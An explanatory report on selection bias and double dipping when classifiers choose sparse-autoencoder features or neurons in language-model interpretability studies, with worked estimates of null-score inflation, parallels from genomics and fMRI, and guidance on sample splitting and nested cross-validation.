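# Selection bias when a classifier picks interpretability features

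## What it means for a classifier to pick a feature

Selection bias in interpretability research arises when researchers use a set of labelled texts to choose a few internal components of a language model, and then use the same texts as evidence that those components matter. Interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining what happens inside it. A typical study starts with a property of text, such as whether a prompt asks for medical advice, and searches the model for components that track it. There may be hundreds of thousands of candidates, so researchers score them all with a statistical procedure and report the top few. A component can score high because it tracks the property or because it happens to match the labels on those particular prompts.

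### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These numbers are its activations. Each layer contains a small feedforward network, the MLP, and the units in the middle of the MLP are the neurons. In many current models neuron $j$ computes

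$$z_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, $g_j$ and $u_j$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. That gives one number per neuron per token.

Neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. This can work if few concepts are present at once.

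The case against neurons has weakened lately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a Qwen model, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Published claims therefore concern both neurons and the learned features described next, and this report calls either one a "unit".

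A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each entry is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, one per entry:

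$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

if each $d_i$ has length one. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term charges for activity, which pushes most entries to zero on any given token. A feature is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each input. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves room for a good deal of information that no feature carries.

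An SAE is trained without labels, so its features have numbers but no names. Anyone who wants "the medical-advice features" has to find them after training.

### How researchers pick the units

For example, a team might have an SAE with 16,384 features and want to report 20 of them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists a 16k width among the public Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, so this size is realistic. The team collects 200 prompts, 100 that ask for medical advice and 100 that do not.

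A feature has a value at every token, so the team must first reduce each prompt to one number per feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum over tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses only the value at the last token. Either method produces a table with 200 rows, one per prompt, and 16,384 columns, one per feature, plus a column of labels.

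The simplest score is the difference in means. Write $\bar{a}_i^{1}$ for feature $i$'s average over the medical prompts and $\bar{a}_i^{0}$ for its average over the others:

$$m_i = \left|\bar{a}_i^{1} - \bar{a}_i^{0}\right|$$

This favours features that run on a large scale. Cohen's d corrects for that by dividing the signed difference by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{1} - \bar{a}_i^{0}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)(s_i^{1})^2 + (n_0-1)(s_i^{0})^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}$$

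Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the group sizes, and $s_i^{1}$ and $s_i^{0}$ are the standard deviations within each group. Mean difference and d can rank features differently. A feature that averages 6 on medical prompts and 4 on the rest, with a pooled standard deviation of 4, has a mean difference of 2 and a d of 0.5. One that averages 0.9 and 0.3, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.5, has a mean difference of only 0.6 but a d of 1.2. Ma and colleagues rank features by d and keep the top 100.

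AUROC ignores scale altogether. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{j \in \text{pos}}\sum_{k \in \text{neg}} \left( \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} > a_{ik}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a_{ik}] \right)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ties are common because SAE features are usually off. A feature that fires on 30 of the 100 medical prompts and on none of the non-medical prompts has an AUROC of only 0.65, because the other 70 medical prompts tie with the non-medical ones at zero.

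All these scores judge features one at a time. A probe can judge them together. A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train to predict the label from internal activations. With an L1 penalty it also does the picking. The training minimises

$$-\sum_{j} \left[ y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j) \right] + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad p_j = \sigma(w \cdot a_j + b)$$

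where $y_j$ is the label of prompt $j$, $a_j$ its row of feature activations, and $\sigma$ now the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The penalty charges the same rate $\lambda$ for the first sliver of weight as for any later one. A weight therefore leaves zero only if the fit improves faster than $\lambda$ as it does so, and most weights never do. A squared (L2) penalty costs almost nothing near zero, so it shrinks weights without removing them. The team raises $\lambda$ until 20 features survive. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used this kind of probe to pick neurons that they associated with hallucination, meaning plausible but false output.

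Joint selection treats near-duplicate features differently from a ranking by d. If two features fire on almost the same prompts, the ranking puts both near the top, while the L1 probe may keep one and drop the other because of a tiny difference in the sample.

Researchers often mix these methods. Kantamneni and colleagues take the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean difference and fit an L1 probe on them, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) follows much the same steps. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses the simplest version to measure dictionary quality. For each of 61 tasks, it reports the one-feature logistic probe with the lowest loss.

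### Selection, null units and double dipping

Selection means every data-dependent choice that leads to the reported units, including choices made outside the scoring formula. The team may have tried five layers and kept the one whose features separated the prompts best. Someone may have read the top examples for 50 candidates and kept the 20 that made sense, or asked a language model to do it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) writes selection as a function $\mathcal{S}$ that takes the dataset $Y$ and returns $\mathcal{S}(Y)$, the question the analyst goes on to ask. With a different 200 prompts, the team might have asked about different features.

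A null unit has no true association with the label, but which units count as null depends on how association is defined. Under the marginal definition, a feature is null if its activations have the same distribution on medical and other prompts in the population from which the 200 prompts were drawn. Under the conditional definition, a feature is null if it adds no information about the label once the other features are known. A near-duplicate of a predictive feature can be null under the conditional definition even though it is strongly associated with the label on its own.

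In a sample, a null feature's d is almost never exactly zero. If all 16,384 features were null, the ranking would still return 20 of them.

Double dipping is using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it as if it had been fixed in advance. Neufeld and colleagues give an example in which an analyst takes a noisy measurement of each candidate, picks the highest, and reports it as an estimate of that candidate's true value. The estimate is biased upward because a candidate tends to be picked when noise raises its measurement. When the candidates had no real differences, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the one picked contained its true value in under 1% of their simulated datasets.

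Neufeld and colleagues trace this worry to the 1940s and quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". They also quote John Tukey, who defended exploring data because there would be few new hypotheses to test without it. Their review covers selective inference, a set of methods that stay valid when the question came from looking at the data.

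Neuroscientists call the same mistake circular analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who see no overall change in a population of neurons, split the neurons by their baseline activity, and find that the initially quiet group became more active. Noise alone can produce that pattern, because if a neuron is chosen for a low first reading, its second reading will tend to be higher.

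### Four claims in the phrase "task-relevant feature"

Suppose the team calls its 20 features "task-relevant". A reader could take that to mean any of the following.

The weakest reading of a classifier's selection is that the selected features predict the label on new prompts. To support this claim, the team needs held-out data, meaning examples not used in any selection step. Kantamneni and colleagues choose among probing methods on validation data and report the winner's AUROC on separate test data. They warn that picking the best of many SAEs by test score could have made SAEs look better than the baselines.

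A stronger reading is that the information sits in these features specifically. Good prediction on new prompts does not establish this, since 20 other features might have predicted equally well. To test it, the team has to look at features that correlate with the chosen ones, and at the sets that the same procedure picks from resampled prompts or from a retrained SAE. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, argue for evaluating detection and localisation separately, partly because an L1 probe picks arbitrary units from groups of correlated ones.

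Another claim is that a feature responds to the concept itself. Prompts that ask for medical advice also contain words like "doctor" and "dose", and perhaps more question marks. A feature that fires on "dose" is not null, and it will do well on held-out prompts from the same source because the word accompanies the concept there too. To test the claim, the team needs text where the words and the concept occur separately, such as pharmacy invoices that list doses and requests for medical advice that avoid the usual vocabulary. Ma and colleagues raise this problem for supposed reasoning features, since written-out reasoning is also full of words such as "Wait" and "But". They treat a high d as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

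Last, a classifier picking a feature doesn't show that changing the feature changes what the model does. To test that, the team has to set the feature to zero (ablation) or add a multiple of its direction to the activations (steering), then measure the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from the model Gemma-2-9B, which continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at probability 0.349. Zeroing the feature that their observational method ranked first barely changed that probability, while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

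Their general proof starts with the function $F$ from activations to the model's output. It adds to $F$ a term that is zero on every activation in the data but slopes in some direction along which those activations never varied. The altered function fits the data equally well, so every correlation, d or probe weight is the same. But the effect of pushing the activations in that direction can now take any value. With 200 prompts, the differences between last-token activations span at most 199 dimensions in a space that usually has thousands, so steering will usually move activations outside the part of the space the data covers.

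This does not make the effect unknowable, because researchers can open the model and compute its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an edit $\Delta$ as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $H$ stands for the activations and the average runs over prompts. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated on another 1,755. Across four pairs of model and SAE, gradient predictions got the direction of a single-feature ablation right in 91–97% of the cases with a nonzero effect. Predictions from a linear probe managed 17–35%. Part of that shortfall may be mundane: a probe that reads only the final token implies no change at all for a feature that never fires there.

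Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a finer scale of six levels. The lowest is a property's statistical presence in the activations, and the highest is an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. They place a successful probe near the bottom. They also caution that the levels are not a chain of implications, and neither are the four readings here. For example, an ablation that changes the output does not show that the feature responds to the concept.

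### What could vary if the study were repeated

Another team repeating the study might draw a different 200 prompts from the same source. It might retrain the SAE with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and get a dictionary in which feature 9,041 has no obvious counterpart. (Neurons avoid this problem because they belong to the model itself.) It might take prompts from emails to a clinic instead of the web forum the original team used, which would change the words that accompany medical questions. Or it might use another model, but comparing the two models unit by unit makes sense only if one is a further-trained version of the other.

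A check on a selected feature usually varies one thing, such as the examples, the seed, the domain or the model, and holds the rest fixed, so passing it is little evidence that the feature would hold up if the others changed. A random split into selection and test halves, for instance, varies only the examples. A classifier could select the same twenty features in every resample of the 200 prompts, even if all twenty were responding to the word "doctor".

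## How much selection alone raises a feature's score

How much luck alone can inflate the top score depends mainly on the number of candidate features and the number of prompts, so an analyst can estimate the inflation before running anything. The estimate is simplest in the worst case, where all 16,384 features are null and the top feature ranks first only by luck.

### The best of 16,384 null features

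Over repeated draws of prompts, a null feature's Cohen's d varies around zero with a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$. With 100 prompts per class that is 0.141. Dividing d by its standard error gives a z-score:

$$z_i = \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}}$$

For a null feature, z roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so about one null feature in 740 has a z above 3. Among 16,384 null features, about 22 will exceed 3 by chance.

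If the features are independent, the chance that all $m$ of them fall below some value $t$ is $\Phi(t)^m$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a single standard normal draw falls below $t$. This gives the whole distribution of the largest z. A standard approximation to its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i] \approx a - \frac{\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi}{2a} + \frac{0.577}{a}, \qquad a = \sqrt{2\ln m}$$

For $m = 16{,}384$, $a$ is 4.41, the middle term subtracts 0.55 and the last term adds 0.13, so the largest z averages about 4.0.

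Multiplying this by the standard error gives a d of about 0.56, which is typical for the top feature in a table of pure noise. If activations are normal with the same spread in both classes, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, so that feature's AUROC would be about 0.65. An analyst who didn't correct for the other 16,383 features would compute a p-value of about 0.00007 for it. The top 20 null features also score high, with an average z of about 3.3, or a d of 0.47.

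With 1,000 prompts per class the standard error falls to 0.045, and the best null feature has a d of about 0.18 and an AUROC of about 0.55. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of prompts, because the largest z grows only with the square root of a logarithm:

| Null candidates | Average largest z | d, 100 per class | d, 1,000 per class | d, 10,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
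| 100 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 16,384 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 34 million | 5.5 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The last row uses the size of the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained. That dictionary has about 2,000 times as many features as the 16,384-feature dictionary, but the best null d is only about 40% higher. Using ten times as many prompts cuts the best null d by more than two thirds.

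### Sparse, heavy-tailed and correlated features

Real SAE features are not normally distributed, since most are off on most prompts. How much this matters depends on the score. Suppose every null feature fires at a fixed strength on 14 of the 200 prompts. The chance that at least one of the 16,384 fires only on medical prompts is a bit less than even. Such a feature would have a d of 0.57, much as the normal calculation predicts, but its AUROC would also be only 0.57 because of the ties at zero. Features that fire less often have lower maximum scores. One that fires at a fixed strength on four prompts cannot get a d above 0.29, even if all four are medical.

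Heavy tails, meaning occasional very large activations, distort the plain difference in means more than the other scores. If a feature fires once in the whole dataset, on a medical prompt, with a strength of 60, its mean difference is 0.6, the same as for a feature that averages 0.9 on medical prompts and 0.3 on the rest. The feature that fires once has a d of just 0.14, and would at any strength, because the one large value raises the standard deviation in proportion to the mean.

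Cohen's d loses this protection when the classes are very unequal. For example, if a dataset has 20 medical prompts and 980 others, and every null feature fires at a fixed strength on 10 of the 1,000, the normal calculation gives a best d of about 0.9. But by chance, around 12 of the 16,384 features will have three or more of their 10 firings among the medical prompts, and three firings there give a d of about 1.5. Datasets for rare concepts often have this shape, and the table above greatly understates the effect of selection on them.

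Correlation between features usually lowers the top score, since near-duplicates do not get separate chances to score high by luck. The reduction is modest even with heavy redundancy. If 16,384 features behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the largest z would average 3.2 instead of 4.0, and the best d would drop from 0.56 to 0.46. Correlation also makes it harder to recognise when a list of top features is due to chance, because near-duplicates score high together and twenty similar features near the top may all reflect the same chance result.

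### Why the bias fades when the signal is strong

In practice some features do track the label, which affects how far the highest score can be trusted. Neufeld and colleagues' simulation also covered cases where one candidate had a real signal. It had 100 candidates, each measured once with noise of standard deviation 1. Ninety-nine had a true value of zero, and the other had a true value of 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium signal) or 7 (strong signal). Over 2,000 datasets per setting, the ordinary 90% interval around the highest measurement contained that candidate's true value 0.85% of the time with no signal, 77.9% with medium signal and 88.8% with strong signal.

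We can check the first figure by hand. The interval extends 1.645 on either side of the measurement, so with no signal it contains zero only if the largest of 100 draws is below 1.645. The chance of that is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, which agrees with the simulation up to random error. With 16,384 candidates, the chance is effectively zero.

A candidate with a strong signal, such as a true value of 7, wins in nearly every dataset, even when its noise is negative. Winning is therefore almost no evidence about its noise, and the interval needs almost no correction. At medium strength, the interval fails mostly in datasets where the wrong candidate won. In a further simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, where the true winner had a value of 4, the ordinary interval covered the truth 93.6% of the time when the true winner was selected and never when another candidate was.

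With 100 prompts per class, true values of 3.5 and 7 correspond to d values of about 0.5 and 1.0. A true value of 3.5 is a medium signal only when the feature is ranked against 99 others. Against 16,383 null features, a feature with a true d of 0.5 would rank first only about a third of the time, while one with a true d of 1.0 would almost always rank first.

The simulation has only one real effect, so its strong-effect case may understate the bias for SAE features a little. If 50 independent features all had a true d of 1.0, the ranking would pick the one whose score was raised most by noise, and its measured d would be about 1.34. A clear gap between the top feature and the others removes the bias, but a strong signal shared by many features does not create that gap.

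Selection can also enter through the labels, for example if a team clusters its prompts by their activations and then looks for features that differ between the clusters. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 200 observations of 20 variables, split them into two clusters, and computed a 90% interval for the difference in one variable. When there were no real clusters, the interval contained the true difference only 37% of the time, because the algorithm drew the boundary where the data happened to differ.

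### Cross-validation after the features have been picked

Researchers often support a selected set of features by training a classifier on it and reporting accuracy. They know not to score the classifier on its training data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues point out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a flat boundary in a 100-dimensional space can separate 100 points perfectly even if the two classes come from identical distributions. The usual safeguard is cross-validation: researchers split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the results. This fails if they chose the features using all the data before splitting it.

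A standard textbook simulation has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 predictors that are random noise, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. The analyst keeps the 100 predictors most correlated with the labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validates a classifier that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbour. Over 50 repetitions, the cross-validated error averaged 3%.

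Because the analyst had used the test samples to help choose the predictors, the 100 chosen predictors had an average correlation of 0.28 with the labels in a random set of 10 samples, when it should have been near zero. If the analyst repeats the choice inside each fold, using only that fold's training samples, the correlation in the left-out samples averages about zero. Steps that don't use the labels, such as dropping features that rarely fire, can be done before the data is split.

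The same thing would happen to the team with 200 prompts. Suppose all 16,384 features are null and independent, and the team takes the 20 with the highest d, standardises them and adds them up. Each has a d of about 0.47. Because their noise is independent, the sum has a d of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.47 = 2.1$, which gives an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of about 85%. Cross-validating the sum would change nothing, because it has no fitted weights and all the overfitting happened when the team picked the features. With 1,000 prompts per class, the AUROC would still be 0.68. Selection therefore raises the score of the set far more than the score of any single feature in it, so a reader who checks only the individual scores will underestimate the bias.

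Geneticists encountered this problem two decades ago, when researchers were reporting that two or three genes, out of thousands, could classify tumour samples almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the standard datasets. In the first, with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes, the cross-validated error was 6.5% with three genes selected outside the cross-validation. When they repeated the selection in every fold, the error was about 15% for rules with more than seven genes. In the second, with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes, repeating the selection in every fold raised the error from zero to about 5%.

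They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples, which destroys any real association between genes and labels, and ran a similar analysis on 20 shuffled datasets. The uncorrected error was close to zero with 128 selected genes and around 10% with only eight. The corrected estimates lay between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% error expected from guessing in proportion to the 40 tumour and 22 normal samples.

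This study's results fit the pattern in the coverage simulation. The bias was nearly the whole result on shuffled labels, but on real labels it was 5 to 10 percentage points, and smaller for leukaemia, where the classes are easier to separate. The tumour classifiers worked, but not as well as their inventors had reported.

### The same error in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, so neuroscientists face much the same choice as someone with an SAE. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them, or 42%, at least one analysis tested voxels on the same data used to select them, and the test was not independent of the selection. Another 20 papers gave too little detail to tell.

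Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested how much this could matter using recordings of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two judgement tasks. They chose voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It decoded both the object category and the task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding dropped to about 75% and remained statistically significant. Both original accuracies were above 90%, so they could not have shown which result would hold up.

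In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) estimated that correlations between brain scans and personality questionnaires should rarely exceed about 0.74, because both measures are noisy. Many published values were higher. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the questionnaire score, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Vul and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of noise. With so few subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass the threshold they used ($p < 0.01$), so every voxel that passed had a high correlation even though the data were noise.

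*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a reply in the same journal, objected that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step way to find regions where a reliable correlation exists. It argued that the survey had asked only how researchers plotted their data afterwards. If the search used a properly corrected threshold, this is a fair defence of the claim that a correlation exists. It does not defend the reported size of the correlation, which was the main complaint of Vul and colleagues.

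A strict threshold makes false positives rare but exaggerates the weak effects that pass it. A team might report only features with a z above 4.5, which excludes every null feature about 95% of the time. With 100 prompts per class, that threshold corresponds to a d of 0.64. A feature with a true d of 0.3 will occasionally pass, and whenever it does, its reported d will be more than twice the true value.

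Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. Some of the main claims may not have depended on the faulty analysis, and the distortion may often have been small, but the team could not tell without a reanalysis.

### When inflation is large enough to matter

A reader can get a rough answer by comparing the reported score with what selection could produce from noise. If $m$ is the number of candidates and $k$ is the number of selected features that the score combines, a convenient yardstick is

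$$d^{*} = \sqrt{2k \ln(m/k)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

For a single feature ($k = 1$) and 16,384 candidates, $d^{*}$ is 0.62 at 100 prompts per class and 0.20 at 1,000. Both values are slightly above the averages in the table, and the best null feature exceeds them about 8% of the time. The count $m$ should include everything the team searched. Trying five layers multiplies $m$ by five, but this raises $d^{*}$ at 100 prompts per class only from 0.62 to 0.67.

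If the reported d is at or below $d^{*}$, selection alone can explain it, so the score is no evidence of an association. Between $d^{*}$ and about twice $d^{*}$, the association is probably real but its size is unreliable. Once the score is several times $d^{*}$, the inflation is small relative to the score. For example, if a feature has a reported d of 2.0 with 100 prompts per class, its true d is probably above 1.2, even if its score had the largest upward noise of all 16,384 features. With 1,000 prompts per class, that lower limit rises to about 1.75.

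Whether selection alone could explain a score can depend on whether the score came from one feature or a set. With 100 prompts per class, selection cannot plausibly account for an AUROC of 0.95 from a single feature, which corresponds to a d of about 2.3, nearly four times $d^{*}$. But noise alone would give about the same AUROC for a sum of 20 selected features scored on the prompts used to select them, since $d^{*}$ for $k = 20$ is also 2.3. With 10,000 prompts per class, $d^{*}$ for that sum is only 0.23, an AUROC of 0.57.

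The formula assumes that the team ranked features one at a time and had classes of similar size. An L1 probe, which chooses features and weights together, can fit noise more closely than a simple sum, and rare features with few positive examples can score far above the formula's estimate. In those cases it is safer to shuffle the labels, rerun the whole selection, and record the best score, as Ambroise and McLachlan did. Repeating this a hundred times shows what scores the procedure gets from that table when there is nothing to find. If the score with the real labels is not clearly higher than those with shuffled labels, the team needs fresh prompts before it can claim anything about the features.

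## Selecting on one part of the data and testing on another

A team that has no fresh prompts can use sample splitting, which means setting part of its data aside before looking at any of it. The team randomly divides its 200 prompts into two halves, each with 50 medical and 50 other prompts. It selects 20 features using only the first half and records them before opening the second. It then computes each chosen feature's d on the second half and runs an ordinary two-sample test. Because it runs 20 tests, it applies the Bonferroni correction, dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by 20 to get 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

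If all 16,384 features are null, the 20 chosen ones will each have a d of about 0.7 or −0.7 in the first half. In the second half, their d values will average zero, with a standard error of 0.2 each, and the AUROC of a classifier that adds up the 20 features will drop to about 0.5.

### Why the test stays valid after any selection

Neufeld and colleagues trace sample splitting back to at least a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox. Write $Y^{\text{sel}}$ for the selection half, $Y^{\text{inf}}$ for the test half, and $p_i(Y^{\text{inf}})$ for the p-value of feature $i$ in the test half. If the selection half turns out to be some particular dataset $y$, and the feature chosen from it is null, then

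$$\Pr\left(p_{\mathcal{S}(Y^{\text{sel}})}(Y^{\text{inf}}) \le \alpha \mid Y^{\text{sel}} = y\right) = \Pr\left(p_{\mathcal{S}(y)}(Y^{\text{inf}}) \le \alpha\right) \le \alpha$$

Once we fix $y$, the choice $\mathcal{S}(y)$ is a fixed feature number, such as 9,041. The equality holds because the halves are independent, so knowing the first half does not change the distribution of the second. The inequality is the usual guarantee of a test for a feature chosen in advance.

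The argument holds regardless of how $\mathcal{S}$ works. It could be a ranking by d, an L1 probe, or a person who chooses a feature after reading examples and doesn't record or remember the reasons. The guarantee also holds separately for each possible selection, so it covers the cases where noise led the team to a bad feature.

### Splitting by document, template or question

The test is valid only if the two halves are independent, and a random split of rows doesn't ensure that. Tokens from one text share a topic, an author and most of their context, so a team that puts some of them in each half tests its features on the same texts it used to choose them. The same problem arises with prompts that share a template, or with several questions about one person. The team should assign all the rows that share a text, template or person to the same half.

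*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect on probes that predict whether a language model will answer correctly. The dataset, ScientistQA, has several questions about each person. With Llama, a small neural network probe had an AUROC of 0.904 when questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed together. The AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.681 with Mistral and from 0.863 to 0.713 with Qwen. Some of the drop may come from the scoring method, because the grouped scores used cross-validation and the random-split scores used a single held-out set. A different detection method lost only 0.009 on the same Llama questions, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on whether the classifier can use information specific to each person.

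Leakage can also lower a score. In the NQ-Swap dataset, each example has two versions with opposite labels, one where the supplied text conflicts with what the model has learned and one where it doesn't. If one version is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has learned the example's wording will get the test version wrong. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 under a random split, well below chance, and 0.56 when both versions were kept on the same side of the split. A team that used random-split scores to choose a layer could easily pick a poor one.

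Grouping by template keeps related prompts from being split across the two halves, but the test half still contains prompts related to each other, and an ordinary test treats them as independent. Suppose each template supplies 20 prompts with the same label, and a feature's activations have a correlation of 0.3 within a template. The standard adjustment divides the number of prompts by $1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so 100 test prompts carry about as much information as 15 unrelated ones. The team can instead average each feature's activations within each template and test the averages. However, a test on only five templates will not be able to show much, and writing more prompts from the same templates will barely help.

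### What to finish before opening the test half

The team should make every choice that affects the claim using only the selection half of the data. These choices include the layer, the SAE width, the penalty $\lambda$ in an L1 probe and, if the team plans to steer the model, the steering strength. The team can use a public SAE trained on general text without retraining it, because its training never used the team's labels.

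Reading top examples to remove incoherent features is also selection, so those examples must come from the selection half. So must the examples used to name a feature. If the team sees feature 9,041 fire on test prompts about dosage and renames it from "medical advice" to "medication questions", the test prompts are no longer evidence for the new name.

Reusing the test half after seeing its results also spoils the split. A team might find nothing in the test half, change the layer, and try again. If it tries five versions of the pipeline and reports the best, and the five results are independent, its chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 23%. The test half has then become part of the selection, and the team needs new prompts to test on.

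Tuning requires data for comparing settings, and one option is to set aside a third part of the data for this. Wasserman and Roeder's *High-dimensional variable selection* (2007) fits candidate models on one third of the data, chooses among them on the second third, and tests the surviving variables on the last. Another option, which doesn't need a third part, is to split the data in half and tune by cross-validation within the first half. *Beyond Support in Two-Stage Variable Selection* (2015) uses this approach and reports "important sensitivity gains".

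Nested cross-validation puts every prompt in the test set once. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes an outer loop that holds out one fold at a time and an inner loop that tunes settings by cross-validation on the remaining folds. All selection and preprocessing, including filling in missing values, happens inside the outer training folds. With 5 outer folds, 5 inner folds and 20 values of $\lambda$, the search fits 500 probes, which is practical for logistic regression.

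Unlike a single split, nested cross-validation selects a new list of 20 features in each outer fold, and the lists may differ. A good average score is therefore evidence that the procedure finds predictive features, but not a test of feature 9,041, which may have appeared in only two of the five lists.

### What splitting costs

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. To see how splitting affects it, suppose one feature has a true d of 0.66, which corresponds to a true z of 4.67 with all 200 prompts. If the team skipped the split, tested all 16,384 features on the full data and applied a Bonferroni correction across them, the threshold would be a p-value of 0.000003, or a z of 4.67 in either direction. The feature would pass about half the time.

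With half the data, the true z falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ to 3.30. To be among the top 20 by absolute d, the feature needs a z above about 3.23 in the selection half, because about 20 null features will exceed that by luck. It has a 53% chance of being selected. In the test half it needs a z above 3.02, the threshold for a p-value of 0.0025, and it has a 61% chance of reaching that. The halves are independent, so its chance of passing both is $0.53 \times 0.61$, or about 0.32.

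The length of the list matters surprisingly little here. If the team keeps 10 features or 100, the power is still about 0.3, since a longer list is easier to enter but imposes a stricter test. The division of the data matters more:

| Share of prompts used for selection | Chance of entering the top 20 | Chance of passing the test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
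| 75% | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

An even split is a sensible default in this example. Splitting the data into thirds and using the middle third only for tuning would give a power of 0.11, so for a dataset this small it is much better to tune by cross-validation inside the selection half.

Neufeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulation with 200 observations and 20 variables. An algorithm divided the observations into groups, and the analyst then estimated each group's mean. They used 50%, 75% or 90% of the observations for selection. Larger shares produced groups closer to the true ones but wider confidence intervals for their means. Sometimes a group had no test observations, so its interval was infinitely wide. Rare SAE features carry a similar risk. If a feature fires on only four of the 200 prompts, there is a 6% chance that all four land in the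 selection half, leaving no prompts in the test half on which it fires.

The loss of power is modest. Using about 250 prompts instead of 200 would bring the power of the split back to 50%. For a feature with a true d of 1.0, power drops only from 99% to 94%.

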